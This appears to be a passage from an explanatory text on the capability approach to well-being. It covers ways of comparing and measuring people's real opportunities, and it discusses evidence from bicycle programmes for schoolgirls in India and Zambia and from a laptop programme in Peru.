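Talking to people is the best way to avoid these mistakes. Ina Conradie did so with women in a South African township, and Khader recommends that aid workers who suspect adaptation discuss it with the people concerned and look for a way forward together. The judge could ask the women in the district why they haven't applied to college and what would have to change before they did. Their younger sisters were children when the colleges opened, so it would also help to see what they do.

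Jansson raises the possibility that a woman who says she doesn't care for education really doesn't, and there may be no way to tell. But a college doesn't need to know this to decide whether to admit her, because being open to women takes nothing from those who prefer to stay away. Uncertainty about what people really want is therefore a reason to give them the option and let them choose. The uncertainty is a much bigger problem when there is money for only one project and somebody has to decide whether the women would gain more from a college or a clinic.

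### Sets that contain other sets

Suppose the judge has settled which abilities matter and now wants to compare two capability sets. For simplicity, each set in these examples consists of the jobs open to a person, and everything else in the two lives is the same.

Rosa can work as a nurse or a carpenter. After taking a driving course, she can work as a nurse, a carpenter or a driver. Her new set of options is larger because it contains both of the old ones and adds another. We can tell this without knowing which job she prefers or how good any of them is. The schoolgirl's case is equally simple, since with a bicycle she can still do everything she did on foot.

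Comparing menus in this way is reliable as long as the judge writes down what each option involves, including how other people will react. When phones made it possible to answer work email at night, many employees came to feel that they had to. They gained an option but could no longer ignore their work until morning without annoying anyone. Their new menu therefore doesn't contain the old one, so the case doesn't show that an extra option can leave someone worse off.

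Comparing two sets of abilities by whether one contains the other often gives no answer. When a bank replaces its village branch with an app, customers can pay bills at midnight but can no longer talk to a clerk. Neither set contains the other, and the same is true of nearly any change that takes something away.

### Counting the options

One could count the options instead, which always gives an answer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible-looking rules leave no alternative to counting. The rules, or axioms, are:

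- *No choice.* If two menus have one option each, they offer the same freedom, namely none.
- *More is better.* A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Now suppose that Paul can pack boxes at night in warehouse A, B or C. The jobs are equally bad and differ only in the colour of the overalls. Rosa, before her driving course, can be a nurse or a carpenter. The axioms lead to a conclusion about them in four steps:

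1. By the no-choice axiom, having only job A offers the same freedom as having only nursing. Add job B to both. By independence, {A, B} offers the same freedom as {nurse, B}.
2. Having only job B offers the same freedom as having only carpentry. Add nursing to both, and {nurse, B} offers the same as {nurse, carpenter}. So {A, B} also offers the same as {nurse, carpenter}.
3. {B, C} offers more than {B}, because more is better. Add A to both, and {A, B, C} offers more than {A, B}.
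4. Therefore {A, B, C} offers more than {nurse, carpenter}.

So Paul has more freedom than Rosa. The same reasoning works for menus of any size, and the longer menu always wins.

Hardly anyone would accept this, so at least one axiom must be wrong. The no-choice axiom is the obvious candidate, since somebody who can only be a nurse seems better placed than somebody who can only pack boxes. A defender could reply that neither has any choice, and that the axioms are meant to measure choice, not how good the options are. But even somebody who cared only about choice should reject independence, because adding job B to nursing gives a person a real alternative, while adding it to job A gives them a job that differs only in the overalls they wear.

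One could treat the three packing jobs as a single option, which would give Rosa two options and Paul one. But deciding whether jobs are similar enough to merge requires judging what matters about a job. If warehouse C were the only one without stairs, a worker with bad knees would not consider its job the same as the others. Counting options therefore depends on first judging what they are worth.

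The number of options people have can also stay the same while their lives improve. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen argues that ridding an area of malaria makes its inhabitants more capable without giving them more options. They gain the option of living there without malaria and lose the option of living there with it, which nobody would want back.

### The best option on the menu

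Economists have often valued a menu by its best option, on the grounds that people will choose that option and the others make no difference to them. If nursing scores 8 points, carpentry 7 and packing 3, Rosa's menu is worth 8 and Paul's is worth 3, which is much more sensible than the result of counting options. But if Rosa lost the chance to be a carpenter, her menu would still be worth 8, even though nursing would be her only option.

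Sen's comparison of fasting and starving shows why this matters. Suppose a devout man can either eat on a holy day, which he values at 6, or go without food, which he values at 9. He goes without. If all the food is then taken away, he can still go without. A judge who looks only at the best option and describes it as "going without food" would still record a 9 and conclude that the man had lost nothing.

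Sen's remedy is to describe the man's action more fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that fasting is "choosing to starve when one does have other options". Sen calls this a "refined functioning". Once the food has gone, the man can't fast. He can only starve, which he might value at 1, so the value of his best option has fallen from 9 to 1.

This works, but the judge has to know what else was on the menu before describing any option on it. If the points are based on what people now want, adaptation affects them too. A woman who has given up on college would give it 0 points, so opening the college would add nothing to the value of her menu.

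### A threshold for each ability

With Nussbaum's thresholds, nobody has to say what a whole menu is worth. The judge takes each important ability separately and asks whether the person has enough of it. Here are three invented people, with scores out of 10 and a threshold of 5 for everything:

| | Health | Schooling | Safety | Political voice | Total | Below the threshold in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
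| Asha | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 | Nothing |
| Bruno | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 31 | Political voice |
| Clara | 9 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 29 | Schooling |

Bruno has the highest total, but by Nussbaum's standard only Asha has everything that justice requires. Nussbaum holds that the ten capabilities differ in kind, and that a government can't make up for silencing someone by giving them excellent hospitals. This seems right for political voice. Her standard also draws attention to gaps that an average would hide, such as a sports star's inability to read.

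Thresholds omit a lot of information, however. Bruno and Clara each fall short in one respect, and the method doesn't show whose situation is worse. If Clara's schooling rose from 2 to 4, she would gain a great deal but still be below the threshold. If Bruno's health fell from 9 to 5, the last column would not change. A judge can deal with these cases by recording how far below the threshold people are and keeping the scores as well as the verdicts. As with the single parent, the judge also has to check that the person can reach all the thresholds at the same time.

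Nussbaum accepts that governments may have to set temporary priorities. When there isn't enough money to bring both Bruno and Clara up to her thresholds, somebody has to decide whom to help first, and the thresholds don't determine who that should be.

### Weights, and why Sen accepts a partial ranking

People can compare abilities by giving them weights. If a unit of literacy is worth half as much as a unit of health, literacy has a weight of ½ relative to health. People disagree about the weights, so Sen proposes working out how much follows from what they do agree on.

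The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with four people who weight literacy at ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅕ relative to health. They all think a unit of literacy is worth between a fifth and a half of a unit of health. Suppose they have to compare three plans for their district. Plan A provides 1 unit of literacy and 2 of health, plan B provides 2 of literacy and 1 of health, and plan C, which is not in the encyclopedia's example, provides 5 of literacy and 1 of health.

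| Weight of literacy | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2.50 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| ⅓ | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| ¼ | 2.25 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| ⅕ | 2.20 | 1.40 | 2.00 |

Everybody ranks plan A above plan B, even though no two of them agree on the weight. They also rank C above B, which requires no weights because C provides more literacy and the same amount of health. They disagree about A and C. Two prefer C, one prefers A, and one thinks they are equally good.

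The result is a partial ranking in which B comes last and A and C remain unranked against each other. Sen accepts this. He doesn't expect people to agree on exact weights, because reasonable people have different ideas of a good life, but he thinks they can often agree on enough to act. Here, they can already reject plan B. Where people lack food, basic health care or any schooling, nearly all plausible weights will lead to the same conclusion.

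The judge could instead choose a single weight, say 0.3, and announce that plan C is better by 2.5 to 2.3. This would give a complete ranking, but the order of A and C would depend on a number that hardly anyone in the district believed in. If there is money for only one plan, the district still has to choose, and its people could vote. If they chose plan C, the judge should report that they chose it, not that the evidence showed it to be better.

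In 2013, Koen Decancq and María Ana Lugo reviewed eight other ways to set weights. In some, researchers calculate the weights from how the abilities are distributed in the population, and in others experts choose them or everything counts equally. Erik Schokkaert has proposed weighting each functioning by how much it adds to people's satisfaction with their lives. Robeyns notes that anything that adds nothing to satisfaction then gets a weight of zero. That could include political rights if people have learned to be content without them.

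All these methods add abilities up, which can be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some abilities are worth little without others. A person with no food gets hardly any benefit from the freedom to travel. If food and travel are each scored out of 10 and count equally, someone with 0 for food and 10 for travel would get the same total as someone with 5 for each, even though the first person is starving. A threshold for food would prevent this, which is a good reason to apply thresholds first and use weights only for people above them.

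### Security, and abilities that lead to others

All these comparisons consider only the options people have today. In *Disadvantage* (2007), the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue that how well off people are also depends on how secure their functionings are. Suppose two tenants live in identical flats, one with a ten-year lease and the other with a landlord who can evict her at a month's notice. Both have a home, but the second tenant's ability to live in hers is worth less because she could easily lose it.

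Wolff and de-Shalit's argument suggests that multiplying the value of what someone has by the chance of keeping it understates the harm of insecurity, because insecurity also limits people's other options, even if nothing ever goes wrong. If the insecure tenant values her flat at 10 and has a one in five chance of losing it this year, multiplying gives 8, which would be too high. Even if the landlord never evicts her, she may save money she would rather spend on her children, turn down a training course because she can't plan that far ahead, and put up with a broken boiler so as not to annoy him.

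Wolff and de-Shalit also noticed that disadvantages tend to cluster, so that the same people have poor health, bad housing and insecure work. They call a functioning "fertile" if having it is likely to bring others, and a disadvantage "corrosive" if it is likely to cause more. An immigrant who learns the local language can look for better work, talk to a doctor and make friends with the neighbours. Someone who becomes addicted to a drug may lose a job, then a home, then contact with family. Wolff and de-Shalit conclude that governments should identify fertile functionings to promote and corrosive disadvantages to reduce, and start with those, because the same effort will do more good there.

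This is sound advice about what to do, but it can lead to double counting in a comparison. Suppose that going to school now will enable the schoolgirl to get an office job at twenty. If the judge is assessing her capability set over the next ten years, the set already includes that job, and giving school extra weight for leading to it would count the job again. If the judge is assessing only this year, the set doesn't include the job, and the extra weight is the only way to account for it.

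## Finding out what people could have done

Edith and Frank are both sixty, live alone in the same town on €20,000 a year each, and spent every night of last year at home. Edith is healthy and could afford to go away, but she prefers her garden. Frank uses a wheelchair and would love to see the sea. The coaches from the town have no lift, and after paying for help at home he can't afford an adapted taxi. No law stops either of them from travelling, so both have the formal liberty to go, but only Edith has the capability. A record of their journeys wouldn't show this difference, because it would be blank for both.

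Most of what is in a person's capability set never happens, while surveys, censuses and company records consist almost entirely of things that did.

What people do is still evidence of what they can do, but it shows ability more reliably than inability. If Edith had gone to the coast in June, that would have shown she was able to go, but her staying at home doesn't show that she couldn't. Even a trip wouldn't have shown that she could pay for it herself without giving up something she needed. Her sister might have paid for it as a birthday present, or Edith might have gone without medicine to afford the fare.

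Researchers have asked people directly about the missing options. They have also tried to infer these options from how much money people need, from what others achieve with the same income, and from whether people have the things that nearly everyone wants.

### Asking people what they are able to do

In *The Development of Capability Indicators*, Anand, Hunter, Ian Carter and colleagues (2009) turned Nussbaum's ten capabilities into a questionnaire with more than sixty indicators. The polling company YouGov put it to 1,048 people in Britain in February 2005.

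The most useful questions covered people's reasons as well as their behaviour. One was whether the person normally had at least a week's holiday away from home each year. The researchers sorted the answers like this:

| Answer | Recorded as |
|---|---|
| Yes | Able |
| No, because of lack of money | Unable |
| No, because of lack of time | Able |
| No, because I did not want to | Able |
| Some other reason | Able |

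Edith would say that she did not want to go, and the researchers would rightly record her as able. Frank's result would depend on which reason he gave. He would count as unable if he mentioned the price of the taxi, but as able if he said that the coaches have no lift, because that would be "some other reason". A mother with two jobs who never has a week free would also count as able.

The researchers treated a question about eating fresh meat or fish in the same way. They sensibly counted vegetarians as able to eat it, but they also counted people who had no time to prepare fresh food. Counting only a lack of money as a constraint is odd in a study of capabilities, since Sen's first example was a person whose difficulty was not a low income. A better survey would include "no suitable transport" and "nobody to help me" among the answers, and report each reason separately so that readers could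 classify them differently.

Other questions covered how often people used their imagination, whether they had lost sleep over worry, and whether they valued other people, none of which is an ability. The question about politics came closer to measuring what people could do, because they had to say whether they were able to take part "if I want to".

Anand and colleagues then looked at which answers were linked to life satisfaction, measured on a scale from 1 to 7. Seventeen indicators had a statistically significant link. With the other indicators held constant, people recorded as able to take a holiday scored 0.27 points higher, and people who had faced racial discrimination when looking for work scored 0.54 points lower. The seventeen indicators covered many parts of life, including housing, family, work and having a plan for one's future, which is some evidence that income alone is too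 narrow a measure.

Any single link is weak evidence, though. Among sixty indicators with no real connection to satisfaction, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. The researchers also reached their seventeen indicators by repeatedly dropping weak ones, which makes flukes more likely to survive. Unexpectedly, people who thought they would face racial discrimination in future job searches were slightly more satisfied than others.

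Satisfaction also can't show whether people judged their abilities correctly, or whether an ability matters, since people can get used to going without it. Far fewer indicators were significantly linked to satisfaction among people aged 45 and over than among younger people. Anand and colleagues suggest that people may partly adapt as they age, though they don't think this explains the whole pattern.

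Health economists wanted something shorter to compare people before and after a treatment, so Joanna Coast and her colleagues developed the ICECAP questionnaires. The adult version has five questions, about security, love and friendship, independence, achievement, and enjoyment. For each one, people choose one of four statements, which range from being fully able to have it to being unable to have it. The researchers convert the answers into a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability), using weights from a survey of the public.

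The OxCAP-MH is a questionnaire for people with mental illness that gives a score from 0 to 100. Its sixteen questions grew out of Anand's work, and their topics include housing, safety, discrimination and influence over local decisions. One is about losing sleep over worry, which may be a symptom of the illness rather than a lack of opportunity.

ICECAP is practical in a clinic because its five questions take a minute or two to answer, but they are too general to identify what is stopping somebody. Frank might truthfully report that he is able to be independent in many things, and nobody would learn about the coaches from his answer.

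People can also be wrong about what they are able to do. A man who has recently begun to use a wheelchair may assume that the coach has a lift when it doesn't. A woman who has always heard that college isn't for people like her may say that she couldn't go, even though the college would admit her and pay her fees. Some people, when asked what they could do, report what they already do. An interviewer can catch many of these mistakes by asking about each step, such as how the person would get to the station, who would pay, and who would look after their mother while they were away. This takes much longer than ticking a box, but the answers supply most of the inventory of characteristics, resources and environment that the judge needs anyway.

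Without those details, a survey of what people can do doesn't explain why they can do it. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the goods people have from the effect of how well people can use them.

### The extra income a disabled household needs

Another method is to work out how much more money Frank would need to live as well as Edith. One could ask disabled people what they spend because of their disability, which *Estimating Disability Costs* (Morciano, 2012) classes as a direct approach. But this would miss some of the most serious needs, especially among poor people. Frank, for example, spends nothing on adapted taxis because he can't afford them.

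Most of the studies discussed here compare households instead. Researchers choose some signs of a good standard of living, such as having savings or being able to replace worn-out furniture. They then estimate how many of these signs households with and without a disabled member have at each level of income, allowing for other differences such as household size. The extra cost of disability is the additional income a household with a disabled member needs to be as well off as a similar household without one.

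Suppose households with an income of €20,000 and no disabled member have, on average, six of the ten items on such a list. Households with a disabled member have five at that income and reach six only at €28,800. The extra cost is then €8,800, or 44 per cent.

Richard Berthoud and colleagues had used this standard-of-living method in Britain by 1993. Zaidi and Burchardt developed it in *Comparing incomes when needs differ* (2003; journal version 2005). They found that the extra costs of disability in Britain were substantial, rose with severity, and were especially high for disabled people who lived alone. Official figures that ignored these costs undercounted disabled people in poverty.

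The economist Wiebke Kuklys estimated in 2005 how much disability adds to poverty in Britain, and Sen quotes her figures in *The Idea of Justice*. Of the whole population, 17.9 per cent lived in families below the poverty line. Among people in families with a disabled member, the figure was 23.1 per cent, partly because disability makes it harder to earn. When Kuklys also allowed for the extra income these families needed, it rose to 47.4 per cent. Lower incomes thus account for about 5 percentage points of the gap between these families and the whole population, and the greater cost of living accounts for about 24, which a government that looked only at incomes would have missed.

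*Estimating the extra costs of disability* (Morris and Zaidi, 2020) applied the method to people aged 50 to 65 in fifteen European countries. Morris and Zaidi estimated the extra cost at about 44 per cent of income for a household where an adult reported a work-related disability, and about 30 per cent where an adult received disability benefits.

To adjust Frank's income, take the 44 per cent to mean that a household like his needs €1.44 for every euro that a household without a disabled member needs. One then divides his income by 1.44. With an invented poverty line of €15,000, the results are:

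| | Income | Divide by | Adjusted income | Below €15,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edith | €20,000 | 1 | €20,000 | No |
| Frank, using 30 per cent | €20,000 | 1.30 | €15,385 | No |
| Frank, using 44 per cent | €20,000 | 1.44 | €13,889 | Yes |

Subtracting 44 per cent from Frank's income, which would leave €11,200, would understate how well he can live. Somebody without a disability who had €11,200 would live as well as Frank would on €16,128, and Frank has €20,000.

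If Frank reports a disability that limits his work and also receives benefits, he belongs to both groups, and whether he counts as poor depends on which figure one uses. Both figures are also averages over many households. Frank lives alone, so if what Zaidi and Burchardt found in Britain holds in his country, an average probably understates his costs.

The method's results depend on which items are on the list. If disabled people want some of the items less than other people do, they will have fewer of them at the same income, and the researcher will wrongly treat the difference as a cost of disability. The method also expresses every disadvantage as a sum of money, including those that money wouldn't remove. With €28,800, Frank might have the same furniture and savings as Edith and take a taxi now and then, but he still couldn't board the coach.

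According to Iriss' *Disability and extra living costs* (2022), a disabled person's extra costs depend on their health and need for support, how accessible their surroundings are, and how much they take part in things. Frank's costs would fall if the coach company fitted lifts, even though his legs were no better. They would also fall if he stopped going out. A low estimate may therefore mean that a town is easy to get around in, or that its disabled residents have given up going out.

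### Comparing people who have the same resources

Martin Binder and Tom Broekel adapted a method that economists use to compare firms, in which a factory is inefficient if another makes more from the same materials and labour. In *Applying a non-parametric efficiency analysis to measure conversion efficiency in Great Britain* (2011), they applied it to a large British household survey from 2005, treating people's resources as the materials and labour, and their functionings as the product.

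Suppose that health is the only functioning measured, and that Carmen and Dev each have an income of €20,000. On a ten-point scale, Carmen scores 8 and Dev scores 6. If nobody with €20,000 or less scores above 8, Carmen counts as fully efficient, and Dev achieves 6 ÷ 8, or 75 per cent, of what seems possible on his income. With several functionings, a person is, roughly, inefficient if somebody with no more resources does better in all of them. One advantage is that the researcher doesn't have to decide how much health is worth compared with housing or friendship.

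Binder and Broekel found that 49.88 per cent of people in Britain were efficient and the rest achieved, on average, about a fifth less than they could have. People who were older, married, self-employed or living around London tended to do better, while unemployed and disabled people did worse.

Efficiency here is relative to a person's peers, so a very poor woman counts as efficient if other equally poor people do no better, even if all of them are hungry. The more functionings a researcher includes, the more people will count as efficient, because almost everybody does better than their peers at something.

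The opposite label can be just as misleading, because a low score isn't evidence that somebody wastes money. If nights away from home were one of the functionings, Edith and Frank would both score zero and look equally bad at turning income into travel, though Edith has spent her time on something she likes better. Anything the survey leaves out can have the same effect. If Carmen's brother is a doctor who treats her for free, she has a resource that Dev lacks, but she will look better at using the same income.

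In *The neglected dimension of well-being* (2012), Binder and Broekel extended the method to changes over time, using British data from 1991 to 2006. This helps where people's tastes are stable. If Edith has always preferred her garden, her tastes can't explain why her score falls one year. But if she took up gardening that year, a change in her tastes could explain the fall, so the researcher would still need to ask her.

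### When achievements can stand in for abilities

Governments need figures for whole countries, and they mostly base these on achievements. Achievements are almost always easier to observe than capabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

The Human Development Index, which Sen helped to design, gives each country a number between 0 and 1. According to the *Human Development Report 2026* from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the figure for the world rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. At this pace, the world will reach what UNDP calls very high human development around 2060, rather than around 2030 as once seemed likely.

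Of the index's three parts, life expectancy is the best evidence of what people are able to do, since few people choose to die young. Years of schooling are weaker evidence, because some people leave school by choice and others sit in class for years without learning to read. Income is a resource, not a functioning, and Frank's case shows how much the value of a given income can vary. The index is also an average, so a rise of 0.001 could mean that everybody gained slightly or that many people gained while others lost.

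The global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses information about individual households on ten indicators. Nutrition, child deaths, years of schooling and school attendance each have a weight of one sixth. Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and possessions each have a weight of one eighteenth. Researchers count everyone in a household as poor if it is deprived in indicators whose weights add up to at least a third. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9 per cent, are poor by this measure. The number is 51.5 million higher than in the previous update, the first rise since the index began in 2010, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026).

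Strictly speaking, these are 1.2 billion people who lack things, not 1.2 billion people who are unable to have them. Sabina Alkire and colleagues (2015), in *Normative Choices in Measurement Design*, explain when one may infer the second from the first. They give four conditions:

- The indicators measure functionings or capabilities, or are good substitutes for them.
- People generally want to reach the minimum level of each.
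- The weights are defensible.
- The cut-off for counting somebody as poor picks out those who really lack capabilities.

The cut-off leaves room for people who go without something by choice. If a woman fasts until she is undernourished, that alone gives her household a score of one sixth, which is too low to count as poor. An Amish family that cooked with wood and refused electricity would score two eighteenths if the index covered the United States. But a household where somebody is undernourished and a child is out of school scores two sixths, which is enough to count as poor, and hardly anyone would choose both.

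This allowance for choice also leaves out some people who don't choose to go hungry. If a household can't afford enough food but lacks nothing else on the list, it also scores one sixth and doesn't count as poor. A lower cut-off would include it, along with more people who are fasting.

Alkire and colleagues describe the result as a partial measure of "unfreedom". They recognize that it doesn't directly show what people could have chosen and may not reflect how much say people have in their own lives. It can also hide differences within a household. The index counts a household as lacking schooling only if none of its older members has completed six years, so a household isn't counted if a son has finished school but his sister has never attended.

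What people achieve is therefore a safe guide to what they could have done when the level is so low that almost everybody would reach it if they could. It is also a safe guide when the person isn't in a position to choose, as with an undernourished two-year-old. This second case covers many of the people in the index, since more than half of those it identifies as poor are children.

We can't safely infer that people were unable to travel, vote, go to college or take a job from the fact that they didn't, because many people turn these things down for good reasons. Comparing groups helps. If wheelchair users in Frank's town make a tenth as many journeys as their neighbours of the same age and income, a preference for staying at home is unlikely to explain the difference. However, we can't tell from the comparison which of them are like Frank. Some wheelchair users also prefer to stay at home,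 and others may have stopped wanting to travel because it was so difficult.

### How much equal incomes leave unequal

The clearest evidence that people with equal incomes differ in what they can do concerns disability. Morris and Zaidi estimate that a household with a disabled adult has about the same standard of living as a household without one whose income is 23 to 31 per cent lower. Kuklys's adjustment doubles the share of people in such families who count as poor. These large effects support what Sen argued from a single imagined case in 1979.

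The evidence for everybody else is weaker. Binder and Broekel's results suggest that about half of people in Britain achieve less than somebody with no more resources, but they don't show how much of the shortfall comes from inability and how much from different aims, luck or help that the survey missed. All these studies measure what people have or have achieved. Inequality in what people are able to do could be smaller than the inequality measured, because people choose some of the differences, or larger, because two people with the same achievements, such as one who fasts and one who starves, may have had very different options.

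None of the figures shows how much of a difference is due to the person and how much to the environment. In Frank's case, nobody could divide it that way, because he could board the coach if either it had a lift or he could use his legs. Nor could anyone say what share of the schoolgirl's ability came from her bicycle.

Finding out what would happen if the coaches had lifts requires comparing Frank with similar people in a town where they do, or comparing his own life before and after the company fits them. Most household surveys cover people's health and income but not their local coaches, so Anand and colleagues recommend linking answers about capabilities to features of the environment that governments can change. A trial in which some towns get the lifts first would be better, because the towns would be less likely to differ in other ways.

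Separating choice from constraint is easier for one person than for a population. Somebody could offer Edith and Frank a free seat on a coach with a lift, and a helper for the day. If Frank goes and Edith stays in her garden, it is fairly clear that Frank was the one who had been unable to travel. If Frank stays at home too, somebody would have to ask him why, because he may never have wanted to go as much as he said, or he may be afraid of being stranded if the lift breaks down.

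## Tracing a technology through the three components

If the coach company in Frank's town fitted lifts, Frank could go and see the sea. To judge whether a technology has enlarged or reduced what people can do, one compares their capability sets with the technology and without it. This takes five steps:

1. Decide whose abilities to judge, which abilities, and over what period.
2. Choose a baseline, which is what the same people could do without the technology.
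3. Ask which component the technology alters.
4. Check that the other two components are in place.
5. Compare the sets with and without the technology, including those of people who don't use it.

The baseline for measuring a technology's effect is what would have happened without it, which can differ from how things stood beforehand. Suppose a village gets mobile phones and a paved road in the same year, and its farmers start selling to more buyers. If researchers used the previous year as the baseline, they would attribute some of the road's effect to the phones. The right baseline is the same village with the road but without the phones. Nobody can observe that village, so researchers look for people who lack the technology but whose circumstances are otherwise as similar as possible.

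### Bicycles for schoolgirls

In the Indian state of Bihar, many girls lived far from the nearest secondary school. The state government began giving a bicycle to girls who continued to secondary school. School attendance was rising anyway, so Muralidharan and Prakash (2017), in *Cycling to School*, had to separate the effect of the bicycles from that trend. They compared girls young enough to get a bicycle with girls slightly too old for one. They then made the same comparison for boys in Bihar, and for girls and boys in the neighbouring state of Jharkhand.

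Suppose that between the older and the younger group, enrolment rose by 12 percentage points among girls and 5 among boys in Bihar, and by 6 among girls and 4 among boys in Jharkhand. Girls therefore gained 7 points on boys in Bihar and 2 points in Jharkhand, where they received no bicycles. The difference, 5 points, is the estimated effect of the bicycles.

Muralidharan and Prakash found that the bicycle programme raised girls' enrolment by 32 per cent and narrowed the gap between girls and boys by 40 per cent. Most of the increase came in villages further from a secondary school, as one would expect if distance had been the obstacle. The number of girls who sat the school-leaving examination rose by 18 per cent and the number who passed rose by 12 per cent, so the pass rate fell slightly. A bicycle helps a girl get to the examination, but passing also depends on her teaching and preparation.

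*Wheels of Change* (Fiala, Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of bicycles for schoolgirls in Zambia. Almost all the girls in the sample walked to school. The journey took about 110 minutes each way, and 35 per cent of the girls reported sexual harassment on it. At 45 of 100 schools, the charity World Bicycle Relief gave bicycles to girls in grades 5 to 7 who lived more than three kilometres away. The 45 schools were chosen at random, so the other 55 provide a good baseline.

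After a year, the girls with bicycles spent about 35 minutes less on each journey than the others. They arrived late 66 per cent less often and missed about five fewer school days a year. Their English scores were no better, but their mathematics scores were 0.11 standard deviations higher, which would move an average pupil past about four in every hundred classmates.

The bicycle is a resource, and it made this much difference because the girls already had the rest of what they needed: a school, roads they could ride on, and families who would let them cycle. Of the 2,471 girls the charity selected, only one turned the bicycle down. Local committees enforced a rule that the girls should use the bicycles mainly for school, which gave a girl some protection if a relative wanted hers during the week.

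The bicycle also reduced an obstacle in the environment. The men who harassed girls were still on the road, but a girl on a bicycle passed them faster. Teasing and whistling fell by about 22 per cent, and the share of girls who missed school or went home early because they felt unsafe fell by about 39 per cent.

Girls who lived furthest away saved the most time, but girls at intermediate distances reduced their absences the most. Fiala and colleagues suggest that the journey may still have been too long for the most distant girls, or that something else kept them at home. An improvement may need to reach a certain size before it gives someone a new option, as in the invented example of the girl with 12 hours in her day.

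Better attendance is good evidence that these girls became more able to attend, since the trial assigned bicycles at random and the group that received them is unlikely to have had keener pupils. But girls without bicycles also went to school on most days, so the trial doesn't show that the girls couldn't attend before. The bicycle mainly let a girl both get to school on time and have another 70 minutes a day for homework, chores or rest.

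### Zambia five years later

For *The Empowerment Paradox?* (2025), Garcia-Hernandez, Prakash and Steinert returned to the same districts in 2022 and interviewed 1,615 girls aged 15 to 19. Of the girls who had received a bicycle, 87 per cent still used it. Many shared it, and 54 per cent said that their father rode it. The bicycle had therefore enlarged other people's capability sets too, though sharing it may have reduced the girl's own, since she couldn't use it while someone else had it.

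The difference in schooling had disappeared. Girls in the bicycle group had completed 8.6 grades on average and the other girls 8.4, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Zambia had abolished fees at public secondary schools in January 2022, which may have helped the second group catch up.

The researchers had expected bicycles to delay marriage and pregnancy, but found the reverse:

| | Bicycle group | Comparison group |
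|---|---|---|
| Married before 18 | 12 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Had ever been pregnant | 33 per cent | 22 per cent |

At the same time, girls in the bicycle group reported more control over their lives, higher aspirations and less violence at home. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the girls used their stronger position to marry well while they could. Their families were better off, more of them reported a bride price (a payment from the groom's side to the bride's family), and more of their pregnancies came within marriage. The researchers cite Sen to support looking at people's real opportunities, and warn against assuming that women who marry later are always freer.

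The figures fit just as well if parents arranged the marriages. A bride price gives parents a reason to marry a daughter off early, and a daughter with a bicycle may bring a higher one. A wedding at seventeen looks the same in the data whether the girl chose it from a larger set of options or her father chose it for her. The girls reported more say in household decisions, which favours the explanation that they chose for themselves, but those reports are about decisions in general. To find out, an interviewer would have to ask each married girl whether she could have refused and stayed at school.

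The comparison is also weaker than the original one. An ethics board did not allow the researchers to use the names from the first study, so they had to find new girls. Near the bicycle schools they interviewed only girls who had received a bicycle, while near the other schools they interviewed any girl of the right age who had attended in 2017. The bicycle group was half a year older on average, which at that age raises the chance of having married or become pregnant. The age gap may account for some of the threefold difference in early marriage, but probably not all of it.

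So the first trial supports a fairly firm conclusion about one ability, getting to school, over one year. The later study measures how the girls' lives turned out but does not show whether they had more options.

### Laptops for pupils in Peru

One Laptop per Child, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a cheap, sturdy computer for children in poor regions. Peru bought about 900,000 of them. In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012) studied 319 primary schools in poor rural areas. A randomly chosen 209 of these schools received a laptop for every pupil and teacher. After about 15 months, they had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the other schools.

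Pupils used the laptops a good deal, and most learned to operate them. They did no better in mathematics or language. The estimated effect on the average of the two scores was 0.003 standard deviations, and the study was large enough to rule out a gain of much more than 0.11.

The fourth step of the procedure explains most of this result. The laptops came with a word processor, games, music programs and a calculator, but no software that taught the mathematics or language curriculum. Teachers had no clear instructions about which program to use for which lesson. Hardly any schools had an internet connection. The government supplied a resource without the parts of the environment that would have made it useful for learning arithmetic.

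Each laptop held about 200 books, in communities where only about a quarter of the pupils without the programme had more than five at home. Yet pupils with laptops read no more than the others. This was not necessarily by choice. Only about 40 per cent had taken their laptop home in the week before the survey. The government would not replace lost machines, so some head teachers kept them locked up at school, and some parents were afraid of having to pay for one, although thieves took only 0.3 per cent of them. Many pupils may also have read too poorly to enjoy a book alone, since only 17 per cent of second-graders in the country met the national standard in language. The 200 books changed very little for pupils whose laptops stayed at school or who couldn't follow the text, whereas a pupil who had the laptop at home but preferred to play outside had the ability to read more and chose not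 to use it.

Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, tested whether teachers had needed more time to learn how to use the machines. They used ten years of records from 531 other rural schools, again assigned at random. They found no significant effect on test scores or on how many pupils finished primary school, finished secondary school or went to university. They found some evidence that slightly fewer pupils moved up a grade each year.

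The fuller working paper, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), helps to explain why. In a 2013 survey of 140 of the schools, teachers in the laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training, but they were no better with computers than other teachers and used them in class for only about 0.8 hours more per week. Their pupils became much better at using this particular laptop, but not at using the internet. The first trial had also suggested a gain in general reasoning. The published version, *Technology and child development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017), called that evidence inconclusive, and the 2013 survey found no clear gain either.

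A missing internet connection may have been part of the problem. Cueto and colleagues cite research by Lakdawala and others, which found that scores in Peruvian schools had risen by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations five years after the schools went online. The connections weren't assigned at random, so the schools that got them may have been improving for other reasons.

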